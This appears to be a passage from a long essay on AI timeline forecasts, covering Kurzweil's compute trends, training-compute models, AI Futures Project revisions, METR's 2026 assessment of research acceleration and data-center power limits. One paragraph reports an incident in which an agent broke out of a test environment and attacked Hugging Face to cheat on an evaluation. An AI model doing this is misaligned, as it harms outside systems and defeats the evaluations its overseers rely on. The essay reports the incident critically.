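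- At least two of the three judges take it for a human.
- Its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people.

The second condition, the ranking, is hard to meet even with a perfect imitation. If the judges were only guessing, the computer would meet it somewhat more than half the time, because it has to do at least as well as two of the three people.

The rules require at least three trials per session but set no number that the computer must pass. They also define a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, whether from inside or outside the body. A strict reading would exclude nearly everyone who uses AI, so the definition will probably come to mean that nobody may use AI during the test. A committee of three, with one member for each side and a neutral third, would settle such questions.

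After the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014, Kurzweil posted a transcript of his own conversation with it and found the chatbot lacking, rather than trying to win on a technicality. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims.

The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor remains open until the end of 2029, though either man can call for an earlier session if he pays for it. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance on the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). That looks a little high beside their median date of May 2029 on another question, about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, which implies only even odds seven months before the bet's deadline.

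### A curve that became a straight line

In 2001 and 2005, Kurzweil's chart of computing price-performance curved upward even on a logarithmic scale, and his 2045 date for the singularity depends on that upward curve. In 2024 he called it "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". A straight line on that scale means a constant doubling time, and the gains he reports confirm this.

| Period | Computing per dollar grew by a factor of | Doubling time |
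|---|---|---|
| 1939–2023 | 20 quadrillion | 19 months |
| 1959–2023 | 1.6 trillion | 19 months |
| 1969–2016 | 2.8 billion | 18 months |
| 2005–2023 | 11,200 | 16 months |

There is a slight speedup, but nothing like the doubling every five or six months that his 2045 calculation requires.

Right after giving the 11,200-fold gain, Kurzweil concludes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". In 2005 he thought price-performance was doubling about once a year. Eighteen yearly doublings would have produced a 262,000-fold gain, more than twenty times the actual one, even without any acceleration.

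A projection Kurzweil made in 2009 is also falling behind. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that computing per dollar had improved a billionfold since he was a student in the 1960s, and "we'll do it again in the next 25 years." That requires a doubling every ten months until 2034. At one doubling every 16 months, the same improvement would take until 2049.

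Other data suggest that progress has slowed. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 forum post, defends the view that growth is faster than exponential and estimates a current doubling time of 11 months. But a former chip designer replied in the comments that a hundredfold improvement took six years from 1997, then nine, then eleven. Those are doubling times of about 11, 16 and 20 months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, measures a doubling time of 2.1 years for the graphics chips used in AI and 2.5 years for graphics chips in general.

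The post places a $270 graphics card from 2023 on Kurzweil's trend. The card gives about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000, but Kurzweil's 2001 fit required 2 × 10¹⁶ in 2023, 250 times as much. A gap of this size is easy to miss on a chart that covers more than fifteen powers of ten.

### What $1,000 buys

To compare real chips with Kurzweil's curve, we need to know which number format was used to measure their speed. A chip works faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, which are more precise, and AI programs can often use either. Manufacturers also advertise a "sparse" speed, twice as high, for calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers. The figures below exclude this doubling.

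The forum discussion gives speeds and 2023 prices for two Nvidia chips. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, cost $1,600 and performs 330 trillion 16-bit or 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The H100, a data center chip, cost $30,603 and performs about 990 trillion 16-bit or 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The last two columns show when $1,000 would buy Kurzweil's 10¹⁷ operations per second, using his 16-month doubling time in the first and Epoch AI's 2.1 years in the second.

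| Chip and format | FLOP/s per $1,000 | Shortfall from 10¹⁷ | At 16 months | At 2.1 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, 8-bit | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 240 times | 2034 | 2040 |
| RTX 4090, 16-bit | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 480 times | 2035 | 2042 |
| H100, 8-bit | 6.5 × 10¹³ | 1,500 times | 2037 | 2045 |
| H100, 16-bit | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 3,100 times | 2038 | 2047 |

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, so even the most favorable case is late. Newer chips don't change this much. He puts the 2024 Nvidia chip at half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, or 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, which is still 200 times too low. If gaming cards have improved at Epoch AI's pace since 2023, $1,000 now buys about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, which is about 90 times too low.

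The H100 looks overpriced here because the table counts only arithmetic. AI companies also pay for memory and for fast links between chips, since a large model has to run on many chips at once. Epoch AI finds that memory capacity and bandwidth double only about every four years, so arithmetic per dollar overstates how fast useful computing has become cheaper.

Scarcity also keeps prices up. One commenter on the forum post cited reports that Nvidia's profit was 80 to 90 percent of the H100's price, and calculated that at manufacturing cost $1,000 would buy more than 10¹⁵ operations per second. That figure is still almost a hundredfold short, even though it uses the sparse 8-bit speed and leaves out research costs.

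### Why AI arrived when the hardware was late

When Kurzweil repeated his dates to leading AI researchers in 2006, there were "polite snickers", one of them recalled in a 2024 New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop neural networks, had also dismissed the forecast of human-level AI by the end of the 2020s, but by 2024 he said it "no longer looks so silly". The AI therefore came roughly when Kurzweil expected, but without the cheap hardware that was supposed to make it possible.

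The main reason is that an AI doesn't have to run on a $1,000 computer. Reaching 10¹⁶ operations per second at the H100's 16-bit speed takes about ten chips, which cost $310,000. That is 310 times Kurzweil's price and far too much for a household, but a company can easily afford the machine and share it among many customers.

Companies have also bought computers with much more computing power than a brain. Kurzweil mentions a Google system that performed 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in 2023. He calls it a virtual machine, but that speed would take more than 6,000 H100s, which would cost at least $200 million at the 2023 price. On his 2005 curve, the same computing power would have cost about $2.6 million.

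By his figures, corporate investment in AI reached $189 billion in 2022, thirteen times the level of ten years earlier. If all of that money had gone into chips, the growth in spending would have increased the computing bought by as much as five years of falling prices, with computing per dollar doubling every 16 months. The computing used to train the largest models grew faster still, because companies concentrated their money on a few systems.

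Better algorithms also helped, because they get the same result with less computing. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, thought machines were at least two decades away from being able to describe what was in an image. The next month Google presented a system that did so, an advance no one could have predicted from computer prices alone.

The 2029 forecast has therefore held up partly because its errors canceled out. Kurzweil expected hardware to get cheaper than it did and software to come from studying the brain, but he did not anticipate how much companies would spend on single systems. The forecast has done better than his critics expected, but it supports his method less than he claims. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher quoted in the New York Times article, warned that trend lines like Kurzweil's do not always continue as people expect.

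Extra spending cannot close the gap in the 2045 calculation in the same way. The calculation assumes that $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ operations per second and that the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computers. Letters from Prometheus projects 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ operations per second by 2045, and 10¹⁹ at most. The lower figures look too pessimistic, because the RTX 4090 was already near 10¹⁵. Extending its 8-bit figure gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ at Epoch AI's pace and 4 × 10¹⁹ at Kurzweil's 16-month doubling time, so even the higher result is at least 2 million times too low. Spending the world's entire economic output on computers would raise the assumed trillion dollars only about a hundredfold. Better algorithms, AI that speeds up chip design, or a lower threshold for the singularity would have to close most of the gap.

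## Forecasts from computing power and from AI doing AI research

Kurzweil's calculation left out better algorithms and the use of AI to build its successors. Since 2020, forecasters have included both. Most of them forecast human-level AI or the start of an intelligence explosion, so their dates should be compared with Kurzweil's 2029 rather than his 2045.

### The cost of training a mind

Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to run a brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead estimated how much was needed to train a system with a brain's abilities. Training matters because a newborn's brain already works but needs about twenty years of learning before it can do a job.

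A brain running at Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ operations per second would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in twenty years. Ten thousand H100 chips at peak speed could do that in about a week. Companies have trained networks with more computation than this without producing a human-level mind, so networks evidently learn less from each operation than a child does. Cotra therefore treated a human lifetime as a low estimate. Her highest estimate, about 10⁴¹ operations, covered all the computation in the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors. Her intermediate estimates assumed networks roughly as powerful as a brain and extrapolated the data they would need from how data needs had grown with size in existing networks.

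The gap between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ is 56 doublings, far wider than the disagreement about how fast a brain computes. Its effect is smaller because Cotra counted more sources of growth than Kurzweil had. Effective compute, the computing used multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, grows with spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. If spending and price-performance each double every two years and algorithms become twice as efficient every year, effective compute doubles every six months and the 56 doublings take 28 years. With growth in price-performance alone, they would take 112 years.

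According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Cotra's median date for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to 2040. She had lowered the threshold to AI that could automate AI research, thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough, and had seen language models improve faster than she expected. None of these changes came from a new measurement of the brain. The date depends mostly on how much weight the forecaster gives to each estimate of the training requirement, which is a matter of judgment.

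### Putting AI on the research staff

Cotra treated better algorithms as a trend that continues on its own. In 2023 her colleague Tom Davidson modeled the research that produces them. He split AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it takes to automate all of them than to automate 20 percent. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over still more.

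Davidson's model uses a standard equation from the economics of growth. In a simple form it is

S′/S = c·R^λ·S^(−β)

where S is the efficiency of AI software, S′ is its growth per year, R is the amount of research and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps, and β how much harder new ideas become to find. Now suppose machines do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so R is proportional to S, and the equation becomes

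S′ = c·S^(1 + λ − β)

with a different constant c. This is Sandberg's rule for the growth of knowledge, with φ = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is larger than β, and it slows if λ is smaller. The question is the same as in Solomonoff's loop, except that improvements in software don't have to wait for a chip factory.

With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Computing and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and the AI Futures Project reports that updated inputs move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, predicts 2034. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published a simpler and deliberately cautious model in February 2026, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Its median date for automating more than 99 percent of AI research is late 2032.

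It's unclear whether the extra detail has made the dates more accurate. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later cofounded DeepMind, used reasoning like Kurzweil's to estimate a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028, and he has kept that estimate. His date now looks more plausible than Cotra's 2050 or Davidson's original 2040.

### What surveys of experts show

Surveying AI researchers is an alternative to modeling, but their answers depend heavily on the question. In a 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for unaided machines to outperform people at every possible task and 2116 for all human occupations to become fully automatable.

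An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that were better than people at every task could also do every job. Consistent forecasts would therefore put the automation of every job no later than that of every task, but the researchers put it 69 years later. They may have pictured robots and software when they read "task", and nurses and judges when they read "occupation". Answers also varied greatly depending on whether the survey asked how likely an event was by a given year or by what year it would reach a given probability.

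The dates are also unstable over time. The same survey a year earlier gave 2060 and 2164. Researchers moved their forecasts 13 and 48 years earlier in the year after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that few had settled views.

The AI 2025 forecasting survey, the most recent whose answers have been checked, asked participants to predict events within the year. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to reach 88 percent by the end of 2025, but it reached 81 percent. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn about half as much revenue as they actually did, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Neither error shows whether forecasters generally predict human-level AI too early or too late.

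### AI 2027 and the five-year revision

The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has openly revised its dates. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

Not all of its authors expected this to happen in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of them, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing in early 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by another coauthor, reports that the median had moved to 2028 by publication. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The same coauthor suggested treating the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile.

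The group forecasts a series of milestones. An Automated Coder is a coding AI so capable that a company would rather lose its human programmers than lose the AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher is so capable that the company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. The difference between the two is mostly "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

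The group used METR's time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which the AI succeeds half the time, or 80 percent of the time. A one-hour horizon must double 11 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. That takes five years if the horizon doubles every 5.5 months, but less than four if it doubles every four months. The forecaster still has to guess what time horizon an AI needs to do a programmer's whole job.

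In December 2025 the group replaced its model. With Lifland's median settings, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder and the new one gave December 2031. A superhuman coder is a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder.

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | about 2 years later |
| new settings, mostly for how time horizons grow | about 1 year later |
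| slower growth in computing and staff | about 1 year later |
| experiments need computing as well as researchers | about 1 year later |

The largest change corrected the old model's assumption that if AI made software research twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast forever. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. A bug had also exaggerated how much AI would help along the way. With time horizons growing at a constant rate instead of accelerating, the old model gave a date of September 2028, which differed from the new model's date by a little over three years.

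Hardly any of this change came from events. Slower growth in METR's 80 percent horizon accounted for 0.6 years, and nearly all the rest came from revisions to the model. Such a forecast therefore needs an allowance of several years for mistakes in the model, on top of the range it produces. Lifland had partly made this allowance. His own median in April 2025 was 2030, later than the old model's, and in December he moved the new model's result for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032.

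The new model also made an intelligence explosion less certain. In *AI 2027*'s model, each doubling of the speed-up from AI took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.3 times the length of the first. In the new model, the median ratio was 1.2 if only research taste improved, and growth at that ratio slows down. But the doublings still got faster in 38 percent of the simulations. The group wasn't sure whether the growth was hyperbolic, which matters more for a singularity than the date of the Automated Coder.

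### Earlier dates again in 2026

By April 2026 the forecasts were moving back to earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had improved its measurements, and new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

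Kokotajlo also lowered the length of task he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle, from three years of a person's work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace. If the pace is constant, roughly a third of his revision comes from his impression of that model.

In August the group added a method that does not need this threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assume that the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals.

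Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2 and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and assumed that the uplift minus one doubles every five months. That quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| none | May 2028 |
| uplift now is 4 | autumn 2027 |
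| uplift now is 1.04 | spring 2030 |
| doubling takes 10 months | early 2030 |
| uplift needed is 32 | autumn 2028 |

Assuming almost no uplift today delays the forecast date by only two years. The method also assumes that uplift will keep growing exponentially, and the evidence for that is poor. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but people are bad at judging how much time a tool saves them.

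In February, METR (2026) reported that many developers now refused to take part in its experiment because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. METR called the results very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown. In July, METR (2026) tried to infer the speed-up from Anthropic's code output per researcher, which had risen eightfold. If coding once took half a researcher's time, a standard formula gives an overall speed-up of √8, or about 2.8. This estimate leaves out any help with other work, but it also assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

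In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was November 2027, with an 80 percent range from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's was January 2030, with a range from June 2027 to October 2070. The two coauthors used the same model and data, so the difference between their forecasts gives some idea of how much a date depends on personal judgment.

### How the group's 2025 predictions turned out

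*AI 2027* made many precise predictions for 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded them in February 2026. They estimated that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July, when they had more data, and to between 70 and 90 percent in August.

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
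| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The score on the coding benchmark started at 72 percent and rose by less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Growth in time horizons was either on pace or a third too slow, depending on the curve used for comparison, because the group's published graph contained an error.

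At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the events the story sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing and staff to slow, so they moved these dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65 percent figure for the pace combines measures that vary widely. A critic at the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the research speedup from AI was only 17 percent of what the group had predicted, by its own estimate, and that the 65 percent came mostly from benchmark scores and data centers. This is a good objection because that speedup drives the intelligence explosion in the story. A reply on the same page, apparently from one of *AI 2027*'s authors, noted that leading AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but it's a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research.

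### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

Much better evidence about research became available on November 5, 2026. From August to October, METR's staff worked inside Anthropic with access to internal data, and they interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives their conclusions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the numbers.

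METR used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's best models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR concluded that progress had become about twice as fast, but would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

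This speed is measured in points, and nobody knows whether a point gets easier or harder to gain as scores rise. The benchmarks consist mostly of well-specified tasks, and models score close to the maximum on more and more of them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone also fit a single jump with the model Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends on models that Anthropic has not released.

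METR also guessed that AI causes "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI still could not independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

The 80 percent estimate is probably honest, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose that it relied on this evidence, and it listed the kinds of evidence missing from the public version. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models. It also acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies if it criticized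 the redactions.

### Why a doubling requires much faster researchers

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains this reasoning step by step. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

AI progress comes from both more training compute and better algorithms. If each supplied half of past progress, and training compute keeps growing at its past rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms supplied two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens this to a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

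Better algorithms in turn require both researchers and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress depends on the square root of each. On that assumption, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she puts today's figure at about ten. Anthropic's employees report a similar speed-up of about 12, though many of them would have expected a large number.

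By this reasoning, the speed-up should grow as AI improves. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year under a naive extrapolation, but stresses that each step is uncertain.

### The November revision

On November 10 the AI Futures Project announced that its authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) names METR's report as the main reason for the change. It also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all intellectual work before 2028.

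They estimate that AI alone speeds progress up to 1.7 times its historical rate. METR's numbers give the same figure, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, the pace in *AI 2027* reached 1.7 around April 2027, so reality would be about five months ahead of the story.

The group tried several ways of getting from this estimate to a date:

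| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| existing model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| extending recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| extending the uplift gained per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| a simple model by Davidson | sometime in 2027 |
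| extending the speed-up that employees report | mid-2028 |

These methods agree, but they are less independent than they seem because most of them rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's report about it. An error in either would move several dates together. The earliest date is also sensitive to which estimates the simulations have to match. When the group also required them to match an estimate of 1.2 for May 2026, the results moved later.

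In August, the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The model may have been wrong, the new estimate may be too high, or both. When METR includes all developers, it estimates that total progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, which would put AI's part at 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates the group often uses, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the low end of METR's range would not be much of a surprise. In February, uplift had been the measure furthest behind the group's predictions. It may have risen sharply since then, but errors in the February or November estimates could also produce the apparent rise.

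| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

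The last step is larger than it looks in the table, because a Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build than an Automated Coder. Lifland now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher at least two years before his August date for an Automated Coder.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction but not as far. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30. Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Mowshowitz thinks many people are reacting to news they should have believed months ago, since the companies had been describing the acceleration. That is fair, but the companies had been almost the only source until METR's report.

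### Patel, Erdil and the limits of more researchers

The prominent podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also shortened his forecast in 2026. Earlier that year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, on November 13, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid advance in mathematics. That advance is good evidence that AI can handle difficult reasoning, but weaker evidence about its research taste, because an AI experiment, unlike a proof, may take weeks and give an ambiguous result.

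Ege Erdil, an economist and AI researcher, still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel released on November 27, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. His median date for full automation was 2040. Full automation covers far more than AI research, so the 13-year gap between his date and the AI Futures Project's exaggerates their disagreement. His 20 percent estimate is a better comparison, and it is still well below what the group expects.

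Erdil has argued that research needs large experiments as well as researchers, so a shortage of computing would soon limit what cheap AI labor can add. How soon depends on how easily one can replace the other, measured by the elasticity of substitution, which Nordhaus used for the whole economy. Suppose researchers and computing matter equally and the amount of computing stays fixed. With an elasticity of 1, as Cotra assumes, ten times the labor makes research 3.2 times as fast, and adding more labor can speed it up without limit. With an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the labor makes research 1.8 times as fast, and no amount of labor can more than double its speed.

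METR's report bears on this, because if AI has really made algorithms improve 2.5 or three times as fast, the elasticity can't be as low as 0.5. But this holds only if AI caused the speedup, and that claim depends on the evidence that Anthropic removed. A bottleneck could also appear later, because labor is growing much faster than computing power. Forecasters who extend the recent trend assume that companies will keep finding enough chips and enough electricity to run them.

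### Leaders who say it has begun

Some company leaders now describe the present as the singularity. Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in July 2026, around the time Altman said much the same. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, connects the remarks with an incident that month in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation.

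Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, objected that the agent was still pursuing a task people had given it, and that OpenAI was able to shut it down. He is right that the incident is weak evidence of a singularity, because a singularity doesn't depend on whether an AI escapes. The relevant evidence for an intelligence explosion in Good's sense is how much AI speeds up the building of better AI. METR's estimate suggests that this feedback loop has started, but it could still level off. Altman's 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* had already described a gradual version, in which each new ability soon comes to seem normal. That definition is so loose that almost any forecast date could be counted as correct.

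### Deliberate pacing as part of the forecast

The AI Futures Project's dates are conditional. In August the project said it was forecasting development "as fast as is technically feasible", and in November it assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. Headlines usually omit the condition, although it can change the answer. For example, if a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 30 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, the overall chance of arrival in 2027 is 42 percent, and a later date is more likely.

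A slowdown is now a serious possibility. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make such a researcher safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. The legislation would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

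A wait of this kind would have a small effect at first. Four new generations of models would add eight to twelve months, enough to move a date from 2027 to 2028. But the effect grows if AI development is accelerating, because the work on each generation gets shorter while the wait stays the same. Suppose the next generation takes six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the ratio in *AI 2027*'s model. Without waits, ten generations take about 19 months, and the formula reaches infinity after 20 months. With a 90-day wait after each generation, ten take a little over four years, and the formula doesn't reach infinity at any finite date. Yudkowsky's missing month of factory construction has the same effect on the curve.

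The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could use the AI they already had to prepare the next model during the wait. Chips would also continue to accumulate, and in December 2025 Kokotajlo suspected that this might make a later intelligence explosion extremely fast. If one capable developer ignored the rule or was not subject to it, the date would depend on how far behind that developer was. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a Superhuman AI Researcher soon after an American company trained one.

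## Electric power and AI computing to 2035

The forecasts that put automated AI research in 2027 to 2029 assume that companies will keep adding computing power at close to the recent pace. Every new chip needs power, so an electricity shortage could delay automated AI research past those dates.

### How much power data centers use

Data centers of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) published in April 2026. The agency then expected them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook* in November put the figure at 1,000 terawatt-hours, an average of 114 gigawatts, which would be around 3 percent of the world's electricity. Their share in 2025 was 1.7 percent, based on total consumption of 28,600 terawatt-hours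 in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*.

AI accounts for most of the growth. In 2025 electricity use rose by 17 percent across all data centers and by 50 percent in those built for AI. The IEA expects AI data centers to triple their use by 2030, a rate of 25 percent a year. It expects growth to slow despite booming investment because power equipment and chips are in short supply.

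Projections for the United States are steeper. In August 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, estimated that American AI data centers had about 5 gigawatts of capacity and could plausibly pass 50 gigawatts by 2030. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, assumes another tenfold increase over the next five years and gets 500 gigawatts in 2035. Running at full capacity all year, those data centers would use 4,380 terawatt-hours, more than all American homes and businesses now buy in a year.

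Horton's figure of 500 gigawatts depends heavily on the starting figure of 5 gigawatts, which now looks too low. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the world's AI capacity at about 30 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025. If half of that was in the United States, as the study with EPRI assumed, the country already had 15 gigawatts. Reaching 50 by 2030 would then require growth of 27 percent a year instead of 58, and continuing at that pace would give about 170 gigawatts in 2035. That is about a third of Horton's figure, but still more than the 120 gigawatts that all of US industry used on average in 2025.

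However, 50 gigawatts in 2030 may be too low. Anthropic predicted in July 2025 that the US AI sector would need at least that much by 2028. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide for Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) calculates that US AI demand could reach 100 gigawatts in 2030 if recent growth continues. These are estimates of what companies would like to use, while the IEA tries to estimate what they will manage to build.

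Forecasts for later years differ far more. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), a paper under anonymous review, adds AI to a standard model of energy and the economy. The model projects that US AI data centers will use 420 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 48 gigawatts, which is close to the estimate by Epoch AI and EPRI. For 2050 it projects only 830 terawatt-hours, or 95 gigawatts. If demand for AI rises faster with income than the model normally assumes, the 2050 figure is about two and a half times as high, but still less than half of what Horton's trend requires in 2035. The model assumes AI spreads through the economy much as other services do, so it is a poor guide to what would happen after an intelligence explosion.

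### Generation, connections, transformers and turbines

A developer needs power plants that can produce enough electricity, a connection that can deliver it, and equipment that can convert it to a voltage the site can use. Any one of these can be in short supply even when the others are not.

The national shortage of power plants is fairly small for now. S&P Global expects requests for about 85 gigawatts of new US data centers by 2030. Supplying them reliably would take about 100 gigawatts of generating capacity, because a grid needs a reserve. Spare capacity at existing plants would cover all but 15 gigawatts of that. But much of it isn't where developers want to build, which includes some of the most crowded grids, such as PJM, which serves Pennsylvania and its neighbors.

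New power plants will not help much before 2030. In a high-demand scenario in Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026), power companies run their existing gas and coal plants more. By 2035 they have had time to build new plants, mostly solar and wind or mostly gas, depending on prices.

Grid connections are a worse problem. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the US has enough electricity but can't get it to the data centers. The median wait for a grid connection has risen from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. About 2,600 gigawatts of proposed power plants and storage are waiting to connect, more than twice the capacity now on the US grid. Many of these projects will never be built, since developers often apply before they know whether they can go ahead. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set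 to grow strongly to 2030* counts about 2,500 gigawatts of stalled projects worldwide, so the two totals must define "waiting" differently.

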